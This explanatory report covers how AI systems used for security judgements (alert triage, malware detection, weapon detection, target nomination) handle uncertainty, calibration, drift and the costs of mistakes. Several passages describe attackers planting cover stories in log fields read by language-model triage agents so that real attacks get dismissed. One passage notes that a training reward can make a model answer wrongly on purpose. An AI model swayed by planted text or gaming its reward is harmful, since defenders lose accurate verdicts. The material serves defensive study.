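# Uncertainty, explanation and manipulation in AI systems used for security decisions

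## What is a security judgement, and what makes mistakes in it different?

A security judgement is a decision about whether something is a threat, in a setting where someone may be trying to influence the answer. Examples include deciding whether an email attachment is malicious, whether a blurred object on a school camera is a gun, or whether a building in a satellite image is a military target. Software has helped with the simpler cases for decades, mostly by comparing files and network traffic with lists of known attacks. Machine learning extended that help to cases no list covers. More recently, large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can operate other programs, have begun to do parts of the investigation, such as searching logs, taking suspicious programs apart and drafting assessments.

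Such a system can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (false positive) is a harmless case that the system judges to be a threat, and a miss (false negative) is a real threat that it judges to be harmless. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, one agent missed 14 of 475 real threats (3%) and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). Its overall accuracy of about 88% doesn't show the difference between these two error rates. Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are real threats. The base rate was 60% in this test, but it is usually tiny in working systems. If almost all the cases were harmless, the same agent would be right only about 73% of the time.

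### Where AI systems make these judgements

In a security operations centre (SOC), a team watches an organisation's computers and networks through tools that raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. First-line staff triage each alert, which means they close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. The software company Elastic uses three AI agents for the first pass in its own SOC. One looks for patterns in past cases, another runs searches and reaches a verdict, and the last writes a summary. The analyst receives a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 100% and a reason of at most 50 words, and can close the case with one click.

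Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that analyses programs of unknown origin. It reconstructs how the code runs, examines each function and logs its findings in a chain of evidence, then classifies the program as malicious or benign. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools had failed to classify. Of the files Ire labelled malicious, 89% were malware. It wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless files, but it detected just 26% of the malware. For one sample from a sophisticated hacking group, Ire's evidence was strong enough to justify automatic blocking.

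Camera systems scan live video for weapons. The American company ZeroEyes runs its software on customers' existing security cameras and reports each apparent gun to a staffed operations centre. A reviewer there checks whether the firearm is real, how the person is behaving and who might be at risk, before the centre calls emergency services and on-site security (ZeroEyes, 2026). The review sometimes takes only three to five seconds. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* reports that the software analysed more than seven trillion frames in the first ten months of 2026 and that customers received 4,659 notifications, or roughly one for every 1.5 billion frames.

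Intelligence assessment has a less tidy output, often a written statement that expresses its uncertainty in words. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) describes the analyst's work as forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations and assessing confidence. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery, already circulates some products that no person has worked on, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The CIA generated its first intelligence report with AI in 2025, and its deputy director expects AI tools to help draft key judgments, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

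Target nomination is the proposal of people, vehicles or buildings for attack. The US military uses a platform called Maven Smart System, in which machine-learning models classify objects in incoming data and attach a confidence score to each detection. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, once a target is formally identified, the platform recommends strike options and weapons, and an officer authorises the strike or refers it for further approval. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. US officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). These accounts do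 not show how much weight its output carried in particular decisions, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) calls the exact manner and extent of its use unclear.

### From an event to an action

Most of these systems turn raw input into a score, then compare the score with a threshold to reach a verdict, which leads to an action. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built this whole process for a simulated company whose systems log about 415,000 events a day. The paper gives the rule used at each step, so readers can work through a case with numbers.

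Suppose an attacker uses a stolen session to sign in from an unfamiliar laptop at night and, minutes later, opens tools that control the company's live services. One detector flags the unfamiliar device with a score of 0.8 out of 1. Canale's preferred method discounts each score by how often its detector fires, because a detector that fires all day carries little information. The weight is w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the score and f is the number of times the detector fires per day. If this detector fires five times a day, the weight is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53; at a hundred times a day, it would be 0.07. A second detector, which fires ten times a day, gives the night-time access a score of 0.9, so its weight is 0.45.

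The system adds both signals to a running risk score for the account's owner. Each signal closes a fraction w of the gap between the current risk r and 1, so r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Starting from zero, the risk rises to 0.53 and then to about 0.74. A threshold is the value at which a score triggers a consequence. The threshold here is 0.7, so the system raises an alert. The risk halves every six hours, so an attacker who had waited six hours between the two steps would have reached only 0.60 and triggered no alert.

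The alert now goes to a language model, along with up to 25 of the underlying events. The model returns a verdict, the events it relied on, and a confidence, which is the probability it attaches to its own verdict. In Canale's basic version, a verdict of "benign" at confidence 0.7 or more closes the alert; a stricter version requires 0.9. The choice of threshold decides what happens if the model answers "benign" with confidence 0.8 when there is a real attack. The basic version closes the alert and the attacker carries on. The stricter version leaves the alert in the queue for an analyst, who can suspend the account.

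Whether 0.8 is good enough depends on calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 alerts it closes at 0.8 are harmless and about 20 are attacks. If it is overconfident, more than 20 are attacks, and an analyst cannot detect this from any single answer.

### Why the mistakes are different

In security, an opponent can study how judgements are made and supplies part of the evidence. This distinguishes security judgements from weather forecasts and medical scans, which also pass through scores and thresholds and go wrong in both directions. Web addresses in requests, email headers and usernames typed into login forms all end up in security logs, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that an attacker can choose each of them before the defender stores it. A language model that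 later processes the log is therefore given text written by the person under investigation. Malware authors likewise decide what their code looks like, and a gunman decides when to take the weapon out of the bag.

Real threats are also rare. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 by the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% recorded attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Identifying a false alarm can therefore require local knowledge that isn't in the log. Rarity also makes testing harder. In *Testing and Evaluation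 of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), from US national laboratories that work on detecting nuclear weapons programmes, warn that sparse data can make it difficult or impossible to assemble a representative test set.

The true answer often comes late, and sometimes never. Staff at the Illinois centre detected most successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks that fell within the study period. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review. A miss then stays out of the statistics unless the damage surfaces some other way. A false alarm is more likely to come to light, because somebody investigates it. An organisation's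 own error records therefore tend to understate misses.

Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct, counting a verdict as correct if it agreed with the analyst's reason for closing the case. If the agent and the analyst both mistake an attack for harmless activity, the case therefore counts as a success. Analysts can also now close a case with a button marked "AI Correct", so their answer is no longer fully independent of the agent's verdict. Malware verdicts are similarly hard to check. Microsoft says that no computable check exists for them and that expert review is the only definitive validation.

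The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences, and which is worse depends on the setting. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) contrasts a missed attack with the extra investigation that a false alarm causes, and the missed attack is usually much worse. In a school, both can be grave. Musa (2025), in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, reported that a gun detector raised no alarm before a fatal shooting near Nashville. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reported that a false alarm over a bag of crisps brought armed police to four teenagers. In target nomination, a false alarm can lead to the deaths of people who posed no threat.

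Mistakes that each do little harm also add up. Simple pattern matching found 73% of the attacks in Canale's simulation but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A tuned method that combined signals found 63% with 11 false alarms a day. Pattern matching missed fewer attacks, but no small team can read thousands of alerts a day, so the attacks among them would go unread.

### Accidental and induced errors

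An accidental error is one that nobody intended, such as misreading a blurred image or mistaking a nightly backup for data theft. A tester can estimate the rate of such errors from a sample and plan around it, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. An induced error is one that an attacker causes on purpose. The attacker can try many variants of an input, keep one that works and use it against every organisation that runs the same system. The error rate before the attacker finds that variant is then a poor guide to the rate afterwards. A detector that errs on one ordinary file in a thousand may err on every file that the attacker has altered in that way.

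Canale found that, without any tampering, the language model removed 90% of the false alarms that reached it but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. It dismissed more attacks when attackers planted cover stories (innocent explanations in text fields they controlled).

An attacker can also learn what mistakes a system makes unprovoked and exploit them. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common designs of LLM agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, and every design missed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches of the surrounding logs came back empty, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. Nobody had provoked these mistakes, but an intruder who knew about them would have good reason to leave as few records as possible. An agent using the same model missed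 only 3.1% of attack-related alerts when it faced an independent challenge and needed stronger evidence to dismiss an alert, so the flaw was not inherent to the model.

### What accuracy leaves out

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* frames the decision to rely on a system as a question of "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The answer depends partly on the system's accuracy on past cases, but also on at least three other properties, any of which an accurate system can lack.

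Honest uncertainty means that a system's stated confidence matches its actual reliability and that it passes a case on when it has little evidence. Accuracy does not guarantee this, because a system can be right on almost all familiar cases and still give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar ones. In Canale's tests, MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, separated malware from harmless software almost perfectly. When Canale trained it without any harmless programs built with one set of Microsoft tools, it gave 18% of those programs a malware score above 0.999.

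A useful explanation helps a reviewer tell whether a verdict is right. An accurate system may give no such explanation, or one that only looks sound. Anderson and colleagues describe an image model that analysed spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time. Its explanations sometimes highlighted the vertical stripes that experts expected to matter, but the model had classified those images as "curtains", a category left over from its earlier training on everyday photographs.

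A system resists manipulation if its verdict and confidence stay right when an attacker shapes the input to change them. Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure this, because their cases were not designed to defeat the system. Confidence needs this protection as much as the verdict does. In the stolen session case, an attacker who could raise the model's confidence in "benign" from 0.8 to 0.95 would get past the stricter threshold too, without changing the verdict.

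## How does an AI system measure its own uncertainty?

The confidence a system assigns to a verdict is itself an estimate. There are several ways to produce it, and each reflects some sources of uncertainty but not others.

### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, when the available evidence fits more than one answer. Suppose a log shows that someone used an administrator's password at 2 a.m. to copy a database. An administrator making a backup and a thief with a stolen password would leave the same record, so even a perfect model could only give the odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps or errors in what the model has learned. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) describes a ransomware author who disguises the code with a technique that was absent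 from the training data. The file may contain everything an expert needs to identify it, but the model has had no examples of the technique to learn from.

*Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by comparison with an ideal classifier, which has learned the true probability of every answer for every combination of features. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that even this classifier would have, and epistemic uncertainty is the possibility that the real classifier differs from it. Both are hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. Any estimate of aleatoric uncertainty has to come from the learned model, which is probably wrong to some degree.

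The remedies differ too. If the log is the only evidence, no amount of training data will distinguish the administrator from the thief, but a phone call to the administrator might. Retraining on similar files would help identify the disguised ransomware, as would running the file in an isolated environment to see what it does.

### Where the number comes from

The classifier's own output is the measure of confidence that takes the least computation to obtain. A malware detector typically computes a raw score z and converts it into a probability of malware with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and 4 becomes 0.98. With more than two classes, a similar formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the verdict, and its probability becomes the confidence.

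Softmax scores identify borderline cases, such as a file that the detector rates 55% benign and 45% malicious, but they are much less reliable for identifying unfamiliar files. The softmax formula always divides 100% among the classes the model already has, even when a file resembles nothing in the training data. Such a file can score far from the borderline, as some harmless programs did in Canale's MalConv test. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes softmax scores as only heuristic estimates of uncertainty.

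Another method is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting settings, and measure how much they disagree. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability a model gives to one of two possible answers. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it rates both answers equally likely. The entropy of the models' average probability estimates the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the total minus this average estimates the epistemic part.

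Suppose two models each put the chance of malware at 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric, because both models rate the evidence as balanced. If one model instead puts the chance at 95% and the other at 5%, the total is still 1 bit. The average is also still 50%, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases. But each model now has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic.

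Ensembles catch some errors that single models miss. Yumlembam and colleagues tested Windows malware detectors on packed malware, which is compressed or encrypted to conceal its contents. Each system could reject verdicts that it rated unreliable. The rate of accepting incorrect verdicts was 22.8% when the rating was based on a single model's probabilities and 16% when it was based on disagreement within an ensemble. In preliminary tests of drone detection, Darling and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that verdicts were less likely to be correct when uncertainty was high. But models trained on the same examples can agree on a wrong answer. Ensembles also require a lot of computation, particularly for models that read whole program files, as *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

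An operator can also estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly, because the model normally chooses each word partly at random and its answers can vary. If the model calls an alert benign in eight of ten runs, the operator can take 0.8 as its confidence. The malware detector in *Quantifiable Uncertainty* similarly bases its confidence on agreement among several language-model agents. Repetition reveals unstable answers but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. Most of the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests habitually dismissed alerts after a search returned nothing. Ten runs of such an agent would probably agree, which would look like strong confidence.

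Finally, an operator can ask the model to state a confidence between 0 and 100%. This needs only one extra instruction and works even when the provider doesn't reveal the model's internal probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, so there is no reason to expect answers given with 90% confidence to be right nine times in ten unless training has rewarded that match.

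### Checking confidence against results

Whatever its source, a confidence figure can only be tested on cases whose true answers are known. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts with similar confidence, often into ten bands, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what turned out to be true:

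Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula p_i is the probability of a threat in case i, and y_i is 1 if the case was a threat and 0 if it was harmless. Lower is better for both measures. Suppose a system gives ten verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each group holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. For the Brier score, a correct verdict at confidence 0.9 contributes 0.1² = 0.01, while a wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The ten contributions total 2.05, and their average, 0.205, is the score. The single confident mistake accounts for about 40% of it. ECE is less sensitive to individual mistakes because it averages within groups, and its value also depends on where the tester draws the group boundaries.

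Developers can often correct poor calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by a constant, T, which they choose using a separate set of labelled cases. With T = 2, a raw score of 4 yields a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.98. This makes an overconfident system's confidence values less extreme but leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

### Good calibration, no detection

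A well-calibrated system can be useless for finding threats. For example, two detectors might score the same 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks. Detector A gives every alert a 1% chance of being an attack. Detector B gives 20 alerts a 50% chance and the rest 0%, and all 10 attacks are among the 20. Both detectors are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. An analyst using detector B can find every attack by reading 20 alerts, but detector A's scores don't help the analyst choose which alerts to read first.

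The Brier score does separate the two detectors, at 0.0099 for A and 0.0050 for B, but both look excellent next to the 0.25 that a detector would score by rating every alert 50%. When threats are rare, a system can achieve a low Brier score mainly by giving every case a low probability, as Detector A does by always guessing the base rate. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for that constant guess.

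Good calibration isn't enough to find a system's own mistakes, as Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. If a system gives every verdict a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but an analyst can't use that confidence to choose which verdicts to check. That requires good ranking, meaning that wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. One measure of ranking is failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

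### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single verdict with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For a classifier, it works as follows:

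1. Divide the labelled cases into two parts. Train the model on one part and keep the other, which contains n cases, for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model fits its true answer badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
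4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and return all those with a score of at most q.

With 99 calibration files and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For a file that the model rates 95% malicious, the set contains only "malicious". For a file rated 55% benign and 45% malicious, the set contains both answers, so the classification remains undecided.

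Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set for a new case contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee applies to any model, however inaccurate, though a poor model will tend to produce large, uninformative sets. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that changing the order of the cases leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they aren't independent, because each card changes what can come next.

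*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reproduces the short proof. If the cases are exchangeable, the new file's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set includes the true answer.

The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when threats are rare. If 1% of files are malicious, a system that always returned the set "benign" would be right for 99% of files and miss all the malware. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the guarantee does not extend to individual classes and that it can fail when class proportions change. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold on threats alone, but to guarantee 99% coverage of threats, the rule in step 3 needs at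 least 99 known threats before it can exclude any answer. At the Illinois operations centre, where 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks, finding that many would mean labelling about 990,000 alerts.

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change after calibration. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The drop in coverage ranged from less than one percentage point in some tasks to more than 70 in others. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight tasks, but the size of the measured change barely correlated with the loss of coverage. An attacker who alters the new cases also breaks exchangeability, as *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found with network traffic.

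### When malware and software change

Malware detection has the longest record of what happens under drift, when real-world data becomes less like the data a system was trained on. Phone makers update their operating systems, developers write apps differently and malware authors adopt new techniques. Drift is partly deliberate, because some malware authors are trying to avoid detection, but nobody had targeted the particular models in the following tests.

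Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from between 2013 and 2025. They trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later ones. The results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, were typical:

| Test apps from | F1 score | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, held out from training | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
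| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Results varied widely from year to year, but the detector got worse only because it missed more malware. False alarms became rarer, so a security team that judged the detector by its false alarms would have concluded that it was improving.

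Detectors perform much better over short periods than over a decade without retraining. *EMBER2024* (2025) tested detectors on files that first appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the newest training file, and the detectors remained accurate. Haque and colleagues' figures therefore show how a neglected detector performs, rather than how a maintained product normally does.

Regular updates only partly solve the problem. Herzog and colleagues simulated 30 months of use, ending in December 2024, for ten Android malware classifiers with 16 ways of scoring confidence. Each month, they updated every system with the correct labels for 400 apps, chosen mainly because the system was uncertain about them. Every system still lost between 0.81 and 1.61 F1 points a month. Thirteen of the 16 confidence scores also became worse at distinguishing wrong verdicts from right ones. One fell from a failure AUROC of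 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than chance.

An analyst who reviewed the 400 most uncertain apps each month, about 12% of the total, would have found only 17–31% of the errors. This is better than reviewing apps at random, but at least two-thirds of the errors would have remained among the more confident verdicts. One method based its confidence on how closely an app resembled typical examples. The 1% of verdicts in which it had the most confidence were wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical error rate for all verdicts.

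Herzog and colleagues also tested four versions of a conformal method. Rejecting uncertain cases raised the F1 score on the remaining ones by 6 or 7 points, but the systems lost accuracy over time about as fast as the classifiers they were built on, and their error rankings worsened faster. On two older collections of apps, however, performance was mostly flat or improving. Even there, confidence could become less reliable while accuracy improved. In one test, a classifier's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

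An AI system's confidence can warn of drift if it falls when new cases look unfamiliar. But sometimes the cases look the same and the correct answer changes, for instance when malware authors start using a feature that once appeared only in legitimate apps. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a model may then remain confident in verdicts that have become wrong. Detecting this problem requires new, correctly labelled cases.

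Recalibrating a detector on old data can make its probability estimates worse on new data. In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) withheld one type of Android malware at a time from a detector's training and calibration. A standard recalibration cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.03 on familiar types, but worsened the Brier score from 0.267 to 0.296 on the withheld types. Half of the apps in the withheld-type tests were malware, and a constant guess of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either score. The experiment covered only four types of malware, but it shows that a low ECE on familiar cases does not guarantee good calibration on new ones.

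### Current language models

At least some of the cheaper language models released in 2026 are still overconfident. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models on a legal task that has no attacker but where, as in alert triage, the right answer may not be among those under consideration. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case and asks which of five holdings (legal rulings) the court cited it for. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these".

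In a pilot with 1,000 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When no listed holding was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with a mean stated confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. When Demir counted every answer with a confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell considerably. The stated confidence was therefore a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, but it was somewhat useful for ranking answers. Demir notes that finding the right cut-off requires labelled data.

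Two "decision models" did much better on the same questions, with ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08. These are language models adapted to return a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first of them, Jev, in September 2026. However, Demir cites other evaluations which found that decision models often overstate the probability of their top option and that their calibration shifts with the wording of a question. High accuracy also doesn't ensure that a model will decline to answer when it should. In the main study, Perplexity's decision model and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tied at about 88% correct on the original questions. When the right holding was missing, the Perplexity model picked a wrong one 57% of the time and Gemini did so 38% of the time.

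Demir also showed that further training can greatly improve calibration. Qwen3-8B, a small model that organisations can run on their own computers, began with an ECE of 0.504. Training it for 90 minutes to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions reduced its ECE to 0.025 and raised its accuracy from 44% to 64%. A version trained on the correct answers had almost the same ECE, 0.023, but was 75% accurate. Even the version trained on Jev's probabilities picked a holding in 31% of the questions where none was right.

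These results come from one legal task, and the text-writing models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. They don't establish how the strongest models would perform on security cases with more time to reason.

A more general remedy is to reward calibration while a model learns to solve problems. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and those that earn a reward become more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns the same reward as one given with 10%. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident of those they compared.

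Training with a reward based on the Brier score produced good calibration. If c is the stated confidence, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. For a model whose true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also gains by getting more answers right. In the experiments, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained for correctness alone.

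Rewarding calibration too heavily can reduce accuracy. With the Brier score as the only reward, a model can earn the maximum, 0, by answering wrongly and stating a confidence near 0. Accuracy fell to almost zero under this reward. If the calibration penalty is doubled in the combined reward, the model earns more on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. On one set of hard questions, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy from 21% to 10%, and the model answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

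Tan and colleagues worked with small models on mathematics and reading questions, where a computer can check each answer immediately. Training a triage model the same way would require the true outcome of each alert, which may take weeks to establish.

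## How should the costs of mistakes decide when the system acts?

### When threats are rare

Suppose a scanner screens a million people, ten of whom carry weapons. It detects 95% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 1% of unarmed people. On average it finds 9.5 of the ten weapons, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,054 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

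πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, d is the share of threats the system detects and f is the share of harmless cases that set it off.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the scanner found every weapon, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only about one in two million of the people the scanner lets through is armed.

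In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. In a longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that nobody had yet measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

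The base rate rises from one stage of screening to the next. Guards who check the people the scanner picked out face a base rate of one in 1,054, about 95 times the scanner's. A second scanner with the same error rates, checking the same people, would leave about nine real alarms and 100 false ones. That assumes the scanners make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if an object such as a belt buckle sets off both.

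A system's probabilities are also only right for the base rate they assume. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct them when the base rate changes from b to b′ and nothing else does. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the correction is

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose a developer trains a malware detector on a set of files, half of them malicious, and the detector gives a new file a 99% chance of being malware. If only one file in 1,000 is malicious where the detector is used, the correct figure is 9%.

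### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

Whether to act on a one-in-1,054 chance of a threat depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a case is a threat, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. The costs can be in money, hours or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. Raising the alarm here means acting on the case, for instance by sending armed guards, while a beep from the scanner is only evidence that raises p.

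If the system raises the alarm, it makes a mistake only when the case is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it clears the case, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Raising the alarm is at least as good when the first amount is no greater than the second, which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 10,000, the threshold is 100/10,100, or about 1%, so the system should act even on cases that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, the threshold is 90%.

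Both costs are differences in outcome between acting and not acting. C_FN, the cost of a miss, is how much worse the outcome is when the system treats a threat as harmless than when it raises the alarm. If guards would arrive too late to prevent any harm, C_FN is almost zero, however terrible the attack.

The costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one annoys the customer, which he counts as a $20 cost. He also counts a $20 benefit for stopping a fraud and a 2% profit on legitimate payments. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is only above 3.8%.

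Suppose that in the screening example a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 10,000. Sending guards after everyone the scanner flagged would cost about 1,000,000. Ignoring the scanner would cost 95,000, because 9.5 weapons that guards could have stopped would get through. Sending guards each time would be worthwhile only if a miss cost at least 1,053 times as much as a false alarm.

### Adding human review

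A cheaper check can change that result. Suppose a person can review a case at cost r and, for now, always reaches the right answer. Clearing the case without review is cheaper if p × C_FN < r, and raising the alarm without review is cheaper if (1 − p) × C_FP < r. The system should therefore:

- clear the case if p is below r / C_FN;
- raise the alarm if p is above 1 − r / C_FP;
- send everything in between to review.

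With r = 5 and the same costs as before, the two thresholds are 0.05% and 95%. The expected costs of each option show why the range is so wide:

| Probability of a threat | Clear | Review | Raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | **2** | 5 | 99.98 |
| 1% | 100 | **5** | 99 |
| 50% | 5,000 | **5** | 50 |
| 97% | 9,700 | **5**, if review were the only option | **3** |

At 97%, raising the alarm costs least because a review would almost always confirm it. Each person the scanner flagged has a 0.095% chance of being armed, which is just inside the review range. Reviewing all of them would cost about 50,000, less than ignoring them or sending guards.

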